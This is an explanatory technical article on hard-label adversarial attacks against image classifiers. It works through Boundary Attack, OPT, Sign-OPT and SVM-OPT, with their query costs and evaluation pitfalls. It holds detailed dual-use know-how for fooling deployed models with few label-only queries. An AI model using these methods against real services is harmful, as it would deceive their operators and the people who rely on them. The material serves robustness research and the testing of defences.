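# Hard-label attacks that search for the shortest direction to the decision boundary

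## What an attacker can learn from labels alone

An image classifier is a program, now usually a neural network, that takes an image and returns one class from a fixed list. Small changes to the pixels, often too small for a person to notice, can make it return the wrong class. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, give the example of a network that correctly returns "tiger cat" for an image but returns "bus" after slight changes to the pixels. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example and the change a perturbation.

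A hard-label attack, or decision-based attack, produces adversarial examples for a classifier when the attacker can submit images and see only the predicted class of each. In one family of these attacks, the attacker measures how far the original image has to move in a given direction before the label changes, then searches for the direction in which that distance is shortest. The attacker needs these distances because a label alone gives almost no information about which direction to move the image.

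### Images as points

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. Inception-v3, a network used in many of the experiments, takes colour images of 299 by 299 pixels with three values per pixel, or 268,203 numbers, usually scaled from 0 to 1. Each image is therefore a point in a space of 268,203 dimensions. The classifier divides that space into regions, one or more for each class, and the decision boundary is the surface where the label changes.

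The size of a perturbation depends on the norm used to measure it. Suppose an attacker brightens one pixel of a two-pixel greyscale image by 0.03 and darkens the other by 0.04. The L2 norm of this change is its Euclidean length, √(0.03² + 0.04²) = 0.05. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel, which is 0.04. Images within an L2 distance of 0.05 form a disc around the original, while those within an L-infinity distance of 0.05 form a square, and at its corners both pixels have changed by 0.05.

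With two pixels, the corners extend only slightly beyond the disc, to an L2 distance of about 0.07, but the gap grows with the number of pixels. Changing all 268,203 values by 0.05 gives an L-infinity distortion of 0.05 and an L2 distortion of about 26. A distortion figure therefore can't be interpreted without knowing its norm, and an attack that does well under one norm may do badly under the other.

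### What the attacker sees and wants

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's parameters and can compute its gradients, which describe how the output responds to a small change in each input value. In a score-based attack, the attacker submits images and sees the probability of each class, or the logits, the raw scores behind the probabilities. In a hard-label attack, the attacker sees only the top class. *GuidedRay* (2026), a paper on targeted attacks, assumes the attacker has no access to the model's architecture, parameters, gradients, logits, confidence scores or training data.

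Researchers differ on how realistic label-only access is. *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems* (2026) calls it the most limited form of black-box access "and hence the most practical", and Brendel and colleagues likewise argued that deployed systems rarely expose their scores. But in *SoK*, a survey of 164 black-box attacks, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) observe that most commercial prediction services return scores for at least a few of the most likely classes. Clarifai, the commercial service that Brendel and colleagues attacked, also returned scores, though their attack didn't use them. Label-only access is best understood as a cautious assumption, because an attack that works under it also works where the service reveals more. Label-only attacks are also useful for testing defences, since a defence that only hides the gradients does nothing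 to stop an attack that doesn't use them.

An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce one the attacker chose beforehand. Targeted attacks are harder, and the attacker usually needs an example of the target class to start from. *GuidedRay* assumes the attacker has at least one such image.

### Why queries are the cost that matters

A query is one image submitted and one answer received. According to Suya and colleagues, an attacker may have to limit queries because services restrict the rate of requests, charge for them, and may become suspicious of a customer who sends thousands of near-identical images. There are exceptions, such as a model that runs encrypted on the attacker's own machine. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) calculated that an attack with a million queries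 would cost $2,400 at Clarifai's prices at the time. *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) put the cost of some rival methods at up to $150 per image.

Ilyas and colleagues compared how many queries their own attacks needed at different levels of access. They ran targeted attacks on Inception-v3 with an L-infinity limit of 0.05. The median attack took 11,550 queries with all the scores, 49,624 with only the top class and its score, and 2.7 million with only the top label. Hiding all the scores raised the median more than 200-fold. The label-only figure rests on 100 images rather than 1,000, and later attacks showed that much of the gap came from the method used rather than from an inherent limit of label-only access. Even so, the gap suggests how unpromising label-only attacks looked in 2018.

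### A loss with no slope

An attacker with full access usually minimizes a loss, a number that falls as the attack gets closer to success. A common choice for untargeted attacks, in the form that Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018), in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack*, use to explain the difficulty, is

loss(x) = max( Z_y(x) − the largest other Z(x), 0 )

where Z_y is the logit of the original class y. Suppose the original class has a logit of 5.00 and the runner-up 3.00, so that the loss is 2.00. A tiny change to one pixel might turn these into 4.99 and 3.01. The label is the same as before, but the loss has dropped to 1.98, and the attacker knows that the change was a good one.

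When the model returns only a label, the attacker can at best assign a score of 1 to the predicted class and 0 to all the others. The loss is then a step function that equals 1 where the model predicts the original label and 0 everywhere else, so it changes only at the decision boundary.

The usual way to estimate a slope without a gradient is a finite difference. The attacker evaluates the loss a small step h to either side of the current point and computes

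[ loss(x + h·e) − loss(x − h·e) ] / 2h

where e picks out one input value. On a flat plain both evaluations agree and the answer is zero, for every pixel, however many queries the attacker spends. It differs from zero only if the boundary happens to pass between the two points. With h = 0.0001, a typical setting, that almost never happens. And when it does, the result is 5,000 or −5,000 whatever the underlying scores are doing, because the size of the number comes entirely from the choice of h. All that the attacker has learned is on which side the wrong label lies. This is why, as *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) puts it in explaining the problem, hard-label attacks have to confine their search to the narrow region around the boundary.

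Ilyas and colleagues got around this by smoothing the step. They started from an image of the target class, added random noise to it many times, and measured the share of noisy copies that kept the target label. That share changes gradually as the image moves, so it can stand in for the missing probability, but each evaluation takes a batch of queries, which largely explains the 2.7 million. The alternative is to minimize the distance to the boundary instead of the loss. This distance is a real number even when the model returns only labels.

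### Optimizing from values, and searching by halves

Once the attacker has a smoothly varying quantity that they can measure with queries, they can use zeroth-order optimization, which minimizes a function using its values, without access to its gradient. *A Primer on Zeroth-Order Optimization in Signal Processing and Machine Learning* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes a common pattern in which the method estimates the gradient from function values, turns the estimate into a descent direction, takes a step, and repeats.

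The obvious estimate perturbs one input value at a time. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, a score-based attack, calculated that one full gradient on Inception-v3 would take 536,406 evaluations this way, two for each input value, and an attack may need hundreds of gradients. They updated small batches of pixels instead. Another answer is to perturb all the values at once in a random direction u, and to average over b such directions:

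ĝ = (1/b) · Σ [ f(x + μ·uᵢ) − f(x) ] / μ · uᵢ

Each term measures the slope of f along one random direction u and points along u if f rises or opposite to it if f falls. If the entries of u are independent standard Gaussian numbers, the parts unrelated to the gradient cancel on average, leaving the gradient of a slightly smoothed version of f. The estimate takes b + 1 evaluations of f, regardless of the number of pixels.

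The gradient estimate is noisy. Liu and colleagues show that the squared error of an estimate from a single direction grows in proportion to the dimension, and that averaging over b directions divides this part of the error by b. With 268,203 dimensions and a few dozen directions, any one estimate is mostly noise, and the method makes progress only because the errors cancel over many steps. Shrinking the step μ does not remove this noise, and if μ is too small, errors in measuring f outweigh the differences being measured. This constrains hard-label attacks, which can measure distances only up to some tolerance. However, a crude gradient is often enough. Chen and colleagues point out that the fast gradient sign method, a well-known white-box attack, uses only the sign of each entry.

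The attacker measures distances by binary search. They take two images, one with the original label and one with a wrong label, and query the point halfway between them. If the midpoint has the original label, the boundary lies in the half next to the wrong-label image; otherwise it lies in the other half. Every further query halves the interval, so ten queries locate the boundary to within about a thousandth of the initial length. If the line crosses the boundary more than once, the search finds one of the crossings, not necessarily the nearest. The idea is older than adversarial examples for neural networks. *SurFree* (2021), which presents a later hard-label attack, traces it to 1997 research on protected images.

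### Boundary Attack

In 2017 and 2018 the standard hard-label method was Boundary Attack, which Brendel and colleagues presented as the first effective one for networks trained on ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 classes. It starts from an image that already has a wrong label (random noise, or a picture of the target class) and moves along the boundary towards the original. Each step combines a random sideways move with a small move inwards, and the attacker keeps the result only if the label is still wrong. The final perturbations were about as small as those of white-box attacks, but on the network ResNet-50 the method took about 1.2 million queries per image to converge, although far fewer were enough to make the change hard for people to see. Cheng and colleagues disputed that Boundary Attack matched white-box attacks, because the comparison had used only one setting of the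 strongest of them, the Carlini–Wagner attack. When they tuned that attack for each image, it reached an average L2 distortion of 1.94 on ResNet-50, against 3.77 for Boundary Attack after about 261,000 queries. Later attacks need far fewer queries. *ADBA* (2024) introduced an attack of the same name that succeeded on about 90% of images within 1,000 queries in its tests, compared with about 80% for the earlier RayS. Both attacks only had to stay within a fixed L-infinity limit, which is an easier task than finding the smallest perturbation.

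### How to read the results

Attacks that keep shrinking a perturbation are usually measured by their distortion at a given query count. The query count matters because almost any of these attacks looks good if it can run long enough. Papers also average distortion differently. Brendel and colleagues report the median squared L2 distance divided by the number of input values, while Cheng and colleagues report the mean L2 distance, so their numbers are not directly comparable.

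When the perturbation limit ε is fixed, an attack is measured by its success rate, the share of images for which it finds an adversarial example within ε and the query budget. The test images should be ones the model classifies correctly, because otherwise the model's own mistakes count as successes. *Back in Black* (2021), a comparison of black-box attacks, warns against comparing success rates across papers, because some count any misclassification as a success while others also impose a query budget or a perturbation limit. It cites two attacks on Inception-v3 with reported success rates of 92.2% and 100%, which are not enough to tell which attack is stronger.

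Average query counts are more misleading, because many papers average only over successful attacks. Suppose two attacks are tested on the same 100 images. Attack A succeeds on the 40 easiest with 200 queries each and fails on the rest. Attack B succeeds on those 40 with 150 queries each and on another 55 with 2,000 each. Averaged over successes, A needs 200 queries and B about 1,220, although B used fewer queries on every image where both succeeded. The weaker attack looks six times better because its average leaves out the 60 harder images on which it failed.

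*Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization* (2019) deals with this by comparing attacks only on the images that the weakest of them fooled. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures, its attack used 33% fewer queries than a rival called Bandits by the plain average, but 53% fewer on the shared images. *Square Attack* (2019) similarly recomputes its figures on images where all the attacks succeed. *Switching Transferable Gradient Directions for Query-Efficient Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2020) adds a second set of averages in which every failure counts as 10,000 queries, the full budget. By that rule, A averages 6,080 queries and B 1,660, which ranks them correctly, but the averages now depend on the paper's choice of budget.

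Research on defences reports robust accuracy instead of the attack's success rate. Robust accuracy is the share of all test images that the model still classifies correctly after an attack within ε. If a model gets 90 of 100 images right and the attack then fools it on 40 of those, its robust accuracy is 50%. This is an upper bound on the model's true robustness, because a weak attack can miss adversarial examples that exist within ε.

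## The OPT attack: turning labels into a distance

In July 2018, Cheng and colleagues proposed an attack that minimizes the distance to the decision boundary, and they presented it at the ICLR conference the following year. They called it Opt-attack, which later papers shorten to OPT.

### The boundary distance

Write x₀ for the original image, y₀ for its label and f(x) for the label that the classifier returns for x. A direction θ is a list of numbers as long as the image. For an untargeted attack, the boundary distance is

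g(θ) = the smallest λ > 0 for which f(x₀ + λ·θ/‖θ‖) ≠ y₀

For a targeted attack with target label t, the condition is f(x₀ + λ·θ/‖θ‖) = t. Dividing θ by its own length ‖θ‖ makes λ an L2 distance. It also means that θ and 2θ have the same g, since they point the same way. The attacker then solves

min g(θ) over all directions θ

and the adversarial example is the point at distance g(θ) along the best direction.

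Minimizing g over all directions gives the distance from x₀ to the nearest adversarial image. This is because any adversarial image x lies on the ray from x₀ in the direction x − x₀, so g in that direction is at most the distance from x₀ to x. Some rays never reach the wanted label, and *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* sets g to infinity for these.

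A two-pixel example makes this concrete. Put the original at (0, 0), let a and b be the two pixel values, and let the label change on the line 3a + 4b = 5. (Real pixel values have limits, which the example ignores.) A ray in direction θ = (θ₁, θ₂) meets the line at

g(θ) = 5‖θ‖ / (3θ₁ + 4θ₂)

provided that the denominator is positive. Along (1, 0) the distance is 5/3, or 1.67. Along (0, 1) it is 1.25, and along (0.6, 0.8), which is perpendicular to the line, it reaches its minimum of 1. At an angle φ from that best direction, the distance is 1/cos φ.

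The same formula shows why guessing directions doesn't work for real images. ResNet-50 usually takes images of 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers. In that many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given one, and the cosine of the angle between them is about 1/388 in absolute value. If the boundary were flat and at distance 1, a typical random ray would cross it hundreds of units away or never. Real boundaries aren't flat, but when Cheng and colleagues tried 480,000 random directions on ImageNet, they found no adversarial example within an L2 distance of 3.11, the average that OPT reached with half as many queries.

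### Measuring the distance

For a new direction, the attacker queries points at distances α, 2α, 3α and so on along the ray until the label changes, then uses binary search between the last two points. In the example, with α = 0.1 and direction (1, 0), the first 16 queries return the original label and the 17th, at 1.7, returns the wrong one. The binary search then takes 14 queries to narrow the interval from 0.1 to below 0.00001, for a total of 31 queries.

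During the optimization, most directions the attacker measures differ only slightly from one they have already measured, so OPT uses a local search that needs fewer queries. The attacker first queries the point at the previous distance v along the new direction. If that point still has the original label, they increase the distance by 1% at a time until the label changes. If the label is already wrong, they reduce the distance by 1% at a time until the original label returns. Binary search then narrows the interval containing the boundary. The search returns the outer end of the final interval, so the resulting point always has the wrong label.

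Suppose the attacker has measured a distance of 1.6667 along (1, 0) and then tries the direction (1, 0.005). The model returns a wrong label at distance 1.6667 and the original label at 1.65, so these two queries bracket the boundary. Another 11 queries, each halving the interval, bring it below 0.00001, the tolerance in the attack's published code (*batch_attack.py*). The attacker finds the new distance, about 1.6557, in 13 queries rather than 31.

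### From distances to a better direction

To decide where to turn next, OPT applies the zeroth-order gradient estimate to g. For a random Gaussian vector u, this is

ĝ = [ g(θ + βu) − g(θ) ] / β · u

with β = 0.005 in all the experiments. The attacker then replaces θ with θ − ηĝ, where η is the step size.

In the example, take θ = (1, 0) and, for simplicity, u = (0, 1). The two distances are 1.6667 and 1.6557, so the slope along u is about −2.2 (exactly −20/9) and ĝ is about (0, −2.2). Subtracting a multiple of ĝ turns the ray upwards, towards the best direction. With η = 0.2, the new direction is (1, 0.44) and the distance falls to 1.15. With η = 0.5 it falls to 1.004, but with η = 2 the ray turns too far and the distance is 1.10. Cheng and colleagues therefore choose a new η at each step with a backtracking line search, which measures g at trial points and shortens the step as needed. The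 search uses extra queries, but the attacker doesn't have to tune the step size by hand.

To reduce the noise, OPT averages the estimates from 20 random vectors. An experiment on MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, suggests that most of the benefit comes from the first few. With one vector, the attack stopped at an average L2 distortion of 2.05 after about 9,800 queries. With five, it reached 1.055 after about 60,000 queries. Using 20 vectors roughly doubled the number of queries, to about 126,000, and lowered the distortion by another 4%, to 1.011.

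The published code also scales u to length 1 before using it. A Gaussian vector with 150,528 entries has a length of about 388, so without the scaling, multiplying u by 0.005 would still leave a length of about 1.9. The change to θ is meant to be small, but it would be almost twice as long as a θ of length 1.

OPT also needs a starting direction. In the paper's experiments, the attacker draws 100 random directions and keeps the one with the smallest g. For targeted attacks, random directions rarely reach the target class, so the attacker can instead point θ at an image already in that class, which guarantees a crossing. *batch_attack.py* does this with the target-class images in a batch of 1,000 training images and starts from the direction with the shortest boundary distance.

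The method so far minimizes L2 distortion. For a limit ε on L-infinity distortion, Cheng and colleagues could have measured λ in that norm directly, but the maximum in the norm makes g harder to optimize. They minimize a smoother quantity instead, the sum over all input values of

( max{ λ·|θᵢ|/‖θ‖∞ − ε, 0 } )²

where λ is again a distance at which the label changes. Only changes larger than ε contribute. If ε is 0.05 and the perturbation changes two pixels by 0.08 and 0.04, the sum is 0.03² = 0.0009, and once it reaches zero the attack has succeeded. Some later attacks take a different route to small L-infinity distortion and search only sign vectors.

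### What one gradient estimate costs

On ImageNet, OPT ended at distances of around 3, so a bracket of 1% is 0.03 wide and takes 12 halvings. Setting up the bracket takes two more queries, so measuring one distance takes at least 14 queries and estimating a gradient from 20 vectors takes at least 280. The line search adds a similar measurement for each step size it tries. OPT used 237,342 queries on an average ImageNet picture, which would allow fewer than 850 gradient estimates even if the line search used no queries. Those estimates would use about 17,000 random vectors in total, in a space of 150,528 dimensions.

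Most of these queries go into precision that the attack may not need. A 13-query measurement gives the distance to five decimal places, but averaging 20 random vectors leaves far larger errors in the gradient. *Sign-OPT* (Cheng, Singh and colleagues, 2019) replaced each measurement with one query that shows only whether the new direction is better. Attacks that use the full differences still have this problem, and *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* gives the binary searches as the reason finite differences are inefficient with labels alone.

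### Where the distance jumps

The method depends on g changing gradually as θ turns. Cheng and colleagues call g "usually continuous" and support this with plots of three classifiers in two dimensions: a circle, a small neural network and a set of decision trees. In all three plots g is continuous, but it is easy to construct a case where it isn't.

Put the original at (0, 0) again, and let the wrong label fill a disc of radius 1 centred at (3, 0). Let it also fill everything to the right of the line a = 6. Straight ahead, along (1, 0), the ray enters the disc at distance 2. As the ray turns by an angle φ, the distance is

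g = 3 cos φ − √(1 − 9 sin² φ)

until the ray only grazes the disc, at about 19.5 degrees, where g is 2.83. Beyond that angle it misses the disc and continues to the line, so g jumps from 2.83 to 6.36. If there were no line, g would jump to infinity. Trouble starts before the jump, too. The first ten degrees of turning raise g by only 0.10, while the last half degree before the edge raises it by about 0.2.

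g changes smoothly where the ray crosses a smooth piece of boundary at an angle, and can jump where the ray only touches the boundary. This problem does not arise if every ray leaves the region of the original label once and never returns. Untargeted attacks are closer to this case, because any wrong label ends the search along the ray. A targeted attack needs one particular class, whose region may be small and surrounded by others, like the disc.

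A jump also distorts the gradient estimate. If θ lies just inside the edge and θ + βu just outside, the estimated slope is (6.36 − 2.83)/0.005, or about 700, compared with a true slope of about 1.3 at ten degrees. The sign is right, since the attacker should turn away from u, but the size depends on β, and this one vector can outweigh the other 19. The line search limits the damage because it measures g before it accepts a step. Measuring the jump is also slow, because the local search grows the distance by 1% at a time and takes 82 steps to get from 2.83 to 6.36.

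Separately, binary search can overestimate g when a ray crosses the boundary more than once. Along (1, 0), the label becomes wrong at 2, returns to the original at 4 and becomes wrong again at 6. If the attacker knows that the label at distance 10 is wrong and searches between 0 and 10, the first query, at 5, falls in the gap behind the disc and returns the original label. The search therefore discards everything nearer than 5 and converges on 6, although the true g is 2.

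The coarse search is meant to prevent this. With steps of 0.3, the seventh query lands inside the disc at 2.1, and the binary search that follows finds the first crossing. But at 19 degrees the ray spends only 0.43 units inside the disc, so a step longer than that can miss it. *batch_attack.py* first looks for a distance at which the label is wrong, then checks 99 evenly spaced points up to that distance and takes the first one with a wrong label. The local search skips this check, so it follows the piece of boundary already found and misses any nearer one elsewhere on the ray. After any of these errors, the attacker still has a valid adversarial example, but it is farther from the original than it needs to be.

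### What the convergence theorem guarantees

Boundary Attack was published without a proof that it converges. For OPT, Cheng and colleagues extend a convergence theorem by Nesterov and Spokoiny from exact function values to values with a small error.

The theorem assumes that g has a finite minimum and a Lipschitz-continuous gradient, meaning that the gradient never changes by more than a constant L times the change in θ. The attacker also has to choose β no larger than δ/(dL), where d is the number of input values and δ is the desired accuracy, and measure g with an error of order βδ². Under these conditions, the attack needs at most on the order of d/δ² iterations to bring the expected squared length of the gradient, averaged over the run, down to δ². Halving δ multiplies this bound by four, and doubling d doubles it. Measuring g more precisely takes few extra queries, because each step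 of the binary search halves the remaining error. If g is only Lipschitz-continuous, so that its slope stays bounded but may change abruptly, the bound rises to order d²/δ³.

Taken literally, the smoothness condition fails even for the straight line 3a + 4b = 5. As θ turns parallel to the line, g grows without limit, so no single L covers all directions. The theorem can at best describe a run that stays among directions where one L works. The length of θ also matters, because doubling θ leaves g unchanged but halves its gradient. A small gradient therefore means little unless the length is fixed. The published code rescales θ to length 1 after every step, but the algorithm printed in the paper doesn't.

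The experiments also meet the condition on β only when δ is too large to be useful. With β = 0.005 and 150,528 input values, δ must be at least 750 times L. Scaling u to length 1 reduces that to about twice L, which is still loose. The theorem is better evidence that the approach is sound in principle than that a given run has finished.

Even a perfect run ends only at a stationary point, where the gradient is zero. In the disc example, (1, 0) is such a point, with g = 2. If another adversarial region lay at distance 1 on the opposite side of the original, the gradient at (1, 0) would still be zero, and the attack would stop there, at twice the minimum distance.

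In *BOSH*, Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2019) measured how much this matters in practice. They attacked one MNIST image from about 400 random starting points with Sign-OPT, which minimizes the same g. The final L2 distortions ranged from 1.36 to 1.55, compared with 1.41 to 1.47 for the white-box Carlini–Wagner attack. The best label-only runs therefore beat the white-box attack on this image, but an attacker with a single run couldn't count on getting one of them. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the spread is wider because label-only attacks can move only along the boundary, while white-box attacks can also move through the regions on either side. They propose running the attack from many starting points at once, repeatedly dropping the worst and drawing new ones near the best. This took about a tenth as many queries as simply restarting the attack.

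### Results on neural networks

Cheng and colleagues tested the attack on 100 random images from each of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks had four convolution layers and classified 99.5% and 82.5% of test images correctly. The ImageNet network was ResNet-50. Each label-only entry in the table is the average L2 distortion of untargeted attacks at the largest number of queries reported.

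| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | 1.011 (126,486 queries) | 0.145 (133,662) | 3.11 (237,342) |
| Boundary Attack | 1.109 (143,357) | 0.150 (220,144) | 3.77 (260,797) |
| Carlini–Wagner (white-box) | 0.992 | 0.101 | 1.94 |

OPT reached a smaller distortion than Boundary Attack with fewer queries on all three datasets. Cheng and colleagues report that OPT needs three to four times fewer queries, which fits the MNIST results better than the other two. On MNIST, OPT reached a distortion of 1.049 after about 52,000 queries, well below Boundary Attack's final distortion. On CIFAR-10, OPT needed about 40% fewer queries. On ImageNet, OPT's distortion was still 4.71 after 127,000 queries, so matching Boundary Attack's final 3.77 must have taken at least about half as many queries as Boundary Attack used.

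The gap between OPT and the white-box attack grew with image size. OPT came within 2% of the Carlini–Wagner distortion on MNIST, but its perturbations were 60% larger on ImageNet. A few difficult images account for part of this, since OPT's median distortion on ImageNet was only 2.07. Cheng and colleagues attribute the gap to their limit on queries and report that it narrows when more queries are allowed.

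Results for targeted attacks were mixed. On MNIST, OPT reached a distortion of 1.85 with about 46,000 queries, slightly lower than Boundary Attack reached with 192,000. On CIFAR-10, the two were about equal for the first 60,000 queries, and then OPT fell behind. At about 141,000 queries, OPT had a distortion of 0.237 and Boundary Attack 0.221. OPT finished at 0.230, while Boundary Attack continued to 317,000 queries and finished at 0.212. Cheng and colleagues don't explain this difference. Local minima are a plausible cause, because Boundary Attack's random sideways moves may carry it out of places where a gradient method stops, but no experiment in the paper tests this.

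Cheng and colleagues also compared OPT with the label-only attack by Ilyas and colleagues, which estimates a probability from noisy copies of the image. They ran targeted attacks on 50 ImageNet images against Inception-v3, with at most a million queries each. At an L-infinity limit of 0.3, both attacks always succeeded, but OPT used 167,080 queries on average and the older attack used 436,561. At 0.15, OPT succeeded on 90% of images and the older attack on 50%. The results show that measuring distances used queries more efficiently than averaging over noise. They don't show how OPT would have done on the original task, because both limits are far looser than the 0.05 that Ilyas and colleagues had used.

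### Attacking boosted trees

Because OPT uses only labels, it can attack models that have no useful gradient, such as gradient-boosted tree ensembles. Each tree applies a series of tests, such as whether pixel 130 is above 0.4, and ends at a leaf that holds a score. The model adds up the scores from all its trees and picks the class with the highest total. A small change to the input usually leaves every test result the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere, and even an attacker who knows the whole model can't follow it.

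Cheng and colleagues attacked two such models. The first, for MNIST, had 100 trees with up to 100 leaves each and classified 98.09% of images correctly. The second, for the particle physics dataset HIGGS, had 255 trees with up to 500 leaves each and separated two classes. On HIGGS, the average L2 distortion fell from 0.346 after about 4,200 queries to 0.170 after about 29,600. On MNIST, it fell only from 0.611 after about 5,100 queries to 0.551 after about 32,200. Fooling the MNIST trees took about half as much distortion as fooling the neural network, despite their similar accuracy.

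The paper overstates this result by presenting it as the first evidence that boosted trees are vulnerable. Kantchelian and colleagues had already published a white-box attack that uses mixed-integer linear programming to find the exact smallest perturbation for a tree ensemble, as *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (2019) describes. OPT was new in needing no knowledge of the trees, and it runs much faster than the exact attack.

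The theorem's smoothness assumption can't hold for these models in general. Each question compares one input value with a threshold, so the decision boundary consists of flat pieces at right angles to the axes, and g is smooth within each piece but not at the corners. For example, suppose the label is wrong wherever a ≥ 1 or b ≥ 1. As the ray turns from the a-axis towards the b-axis, g rises from 1 to 1.41 at 45 degrees, where its slope jumps from 1.41 to −1.41, and then falls back to 1. At that corner g is continuous but its gradient isn't, so the bound of order d/δ² no longer applies, though the weaker one could.

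Other arrangements can make g discontinuous too. Suppose the label is wrong where a ≥ 1 and b ≤ 0.5, and also where a ≥ 2. A ray just below 26.6 degrees hits the first region at a distance of 1.12, while a ray just above that angle passes over the region's corner and travels on to 2.24. Trees can produce steps like this wherever a region has a corner. The paper's plot of a tree model shows a continuous g, but it covers only one model in two dimensions. Networks built from ReLU units, a common piecewise-linear component, also have boundaries made of flat pieces, so they too have kinks.

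OPT worked on the trees anyway, probably because most small turns of the ray stay on one flat piece, where the slope is accurate. It is less certain how close OPT comes to the true minimum. *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* compared OPT with the exact attack on models of 200 trees and found comparable L-infinity distortions. But *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles* (2020) introduced an attack designed for trees that ran 3 to 72 times faster than label-only and other heuristic attacks and found smaller perturbations on every dataset. On an MNIST model with 200 trees per class, that attack's L-infinity perturbation was still 2.07 times the exact minimum, which suggests that the label-only attacks were even further from it. The starting point also matters more for trees. When Xiao and colleagues ran Sign-OPT on a boosted-tree model from many random starts,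 the final distortions for a single MNIST image ranged from 0.5 to 1.5.

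## Sign-OPT: one query per trial direction

Sign-OPT minimizes the same boundary distance g(θ) as OPT but uses one query for each trial direction, where OPT runs a binary search. Cheng and colleagues, some of whom had worked on OPT, published it in 2019 and presented it at ICLR in 2020.

### The sign query

The attacker has already measured g(θ) for the current direction. They tilt the ray slightly, to θ + βu, where u is a random vector and β is a small number. Then they query the point at the old distance along the new ray:

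x₀ + g(θ) · (θ + βu)/‖θ + βu‖

If this point has a wrong label, the new ray has already crossed the boundary. Turning towards u therefore shortens the distance, and the attacker records −1. If the point still has the original label, the attacker records +1. In a targeted attack, the attacker records −1 when the point has the target label.

For the earlier line 3a + 4b = 5, θ = (1, 0) gives g(θ) = 1.667. With u = (0, 1) and β = 0.1, the tilted ray points along (1, 0.1) and the tested point is (1.658, 0.166). There 3a + 4b is 5.64, which is above 5, so the label has changed and the attacker records −1. With u = (0, −1), the sum is 4.31, so the label is still the original one and the attacker records +1. OPT would also have found that the first tilt shortens the distance from 1.667 to 1.478. Sign-OPT doesn't measure the new distance, so it needs only one query per tilt, far fewer than OPT.

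A recorded −1 is always right, because a wrong label at the old distance means the boundary is at most that far away. A +1 can be wrong if the new ray passes through a thin misclassified region before reaching the tested point.

The tilt β has to be small, and much smaller for images than for the two-pixel example. A random tilt moves the ray mostly sideways, which makes the path to a flat boundary longer. In 150,528 dimensions, with u of length 1 and β = 0.1, a typical tilt towards the boundary shortens the path only if the ray is more than 87 degrees away from the best direction. With β = 0.001, 11 degrees is enough. But β is too small if the attacker has overestimated g(θ) by more than the tilt changes it. The tested point then has a wrong label for both u and −u, so the attacker learns nothing from the query.

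### From 200 answers to a step

The attacker repeats the query with Q random vectors and combines the answers into an estimate of the gradient:

ĝ = (1/Q) · Σ s_q · u_q

where s_q is the +1 or −1 recorded for the vector u_q. In the example, u = (0, 1) contributes −1 · (0, 1) = (0, −1), and u = (0, −1) contributes +1 · (0, −1), which is the same vector. The attacker then replaces θ with θ − ηĝ, which turns the ray upwards to (1, η). A step size of η = 4/3 would point it straight at the line.

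Cheng and colleagues use Q = 200, so a full step takes 200 sign queries, then a line search for η like the one in OPT, then a new binary search for g(θ). The binary search is repeated because the next round of sign queries needs an accurate g(θ). The attacker chooses the starting direction as in OPT.

The 200 sign queries are fewer than the 280 or more that OPT needs to estimate a gradient from 20 vectors. Measuring all 200 distances by binary search would take about 2,800 queries.

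Sign queries also prevent a jump in g from distorting the estimate as it can in OPT, because every vector gets the same weight regardless of the jump's size.

In tests by Cheng and colleagues, changing Q didn't change the attack's final distortion. A small Q slowed the attack by making the estimates noisier, while a large Q made each step use more queries. The line search and the new distance measurement also use queries at every step regardless of Q, so a very small Q wastes much of the query budget on them.

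### SVM-OPT

Cheng and colleagues also tried a more careful way of using the answers. Each answer shows on which side of a plane the gradient lies: it makes an acute angle with u_q if the answer is +1 and an obtuse one if it is −1. The attacker can therefore look for a vector z that agrees with all 200 answers. Among the many that do, SVM-OPT picks the solution of

min ‖z‖² subject to s_q · (z · u_q) ≥ 1 for every q

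This is the problem that a support vector machine, a standard method for separating two classes of points, solves during training. (The paper prints the constraint as z · u_q ≥ s_q, which wouldn't force the right sign when the answer is −1, so this is presumably a slip.)

SVM-OPT performed about the same as Sign-OPT in all settings, and Cheng and colleagues used the simpler attack for the rest of their experiments. The two perform alike because their estimates are nearly the same. If the vectors u_q all have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other, the shortest z that satisfies the constraints is exactly Σ s_q · u_q, which is the Sign-OPT estimate up to its scale. In a space with 150,528 dimensions, 200 random vectors are very nearly perpendicular, so solving the optimization problem changes the estimate little.

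### Signs of answers and signs of pixels

ZO-SignSGD, an earlier score-based method, reduces every entry of the gradient estimate to its sign, +1 or −1, so each step changes all input values by the same amount. Sign-OPT instead takes the sign of one number per trial vector, the change in g, and leaves the vector unchanged.

Suppose the attacker tries a single vector u = (0.1, −2.0) and the answer is −1. The Sign-OPT estimate is then (−0.1, 2.0). It gives the second pixel much more weight because the tilt barely changed the first, so the answer depended almost entirely on the second. ZO-SignSGD would turn this estimate into (−1, 1), which weights both pixels equally. For Gaussian vectors and a gradient spread over many pixels, this lowers the cosine between the estimate and the true gradient by about a fifth.

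To separate the two effects, Cheng and colleagues adapted ZO-SignSGD to the hard-label setting. It was inefficient when it measured distances by binary search. Replacing the binary searches with sign queries reduced the number of queries it needed, so that gain came from the sign query alone. Sign-OPT did better still, which they attributed to keeping the sizes of the entries in u. They plot these results but don't quantify either gain.

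### How accurate the estimate is

Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-Label Attacks with Transfer-Based Priors*, calculated how closely the Sign-OPT estimate lines up with the true gradient of g. They measured this by the cosine of the angle between the two, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Their version of the attack uses random unit vectors that are perpendicular to each other, and they assumed the tilt is small enough for every answer to match the sign of the slope.

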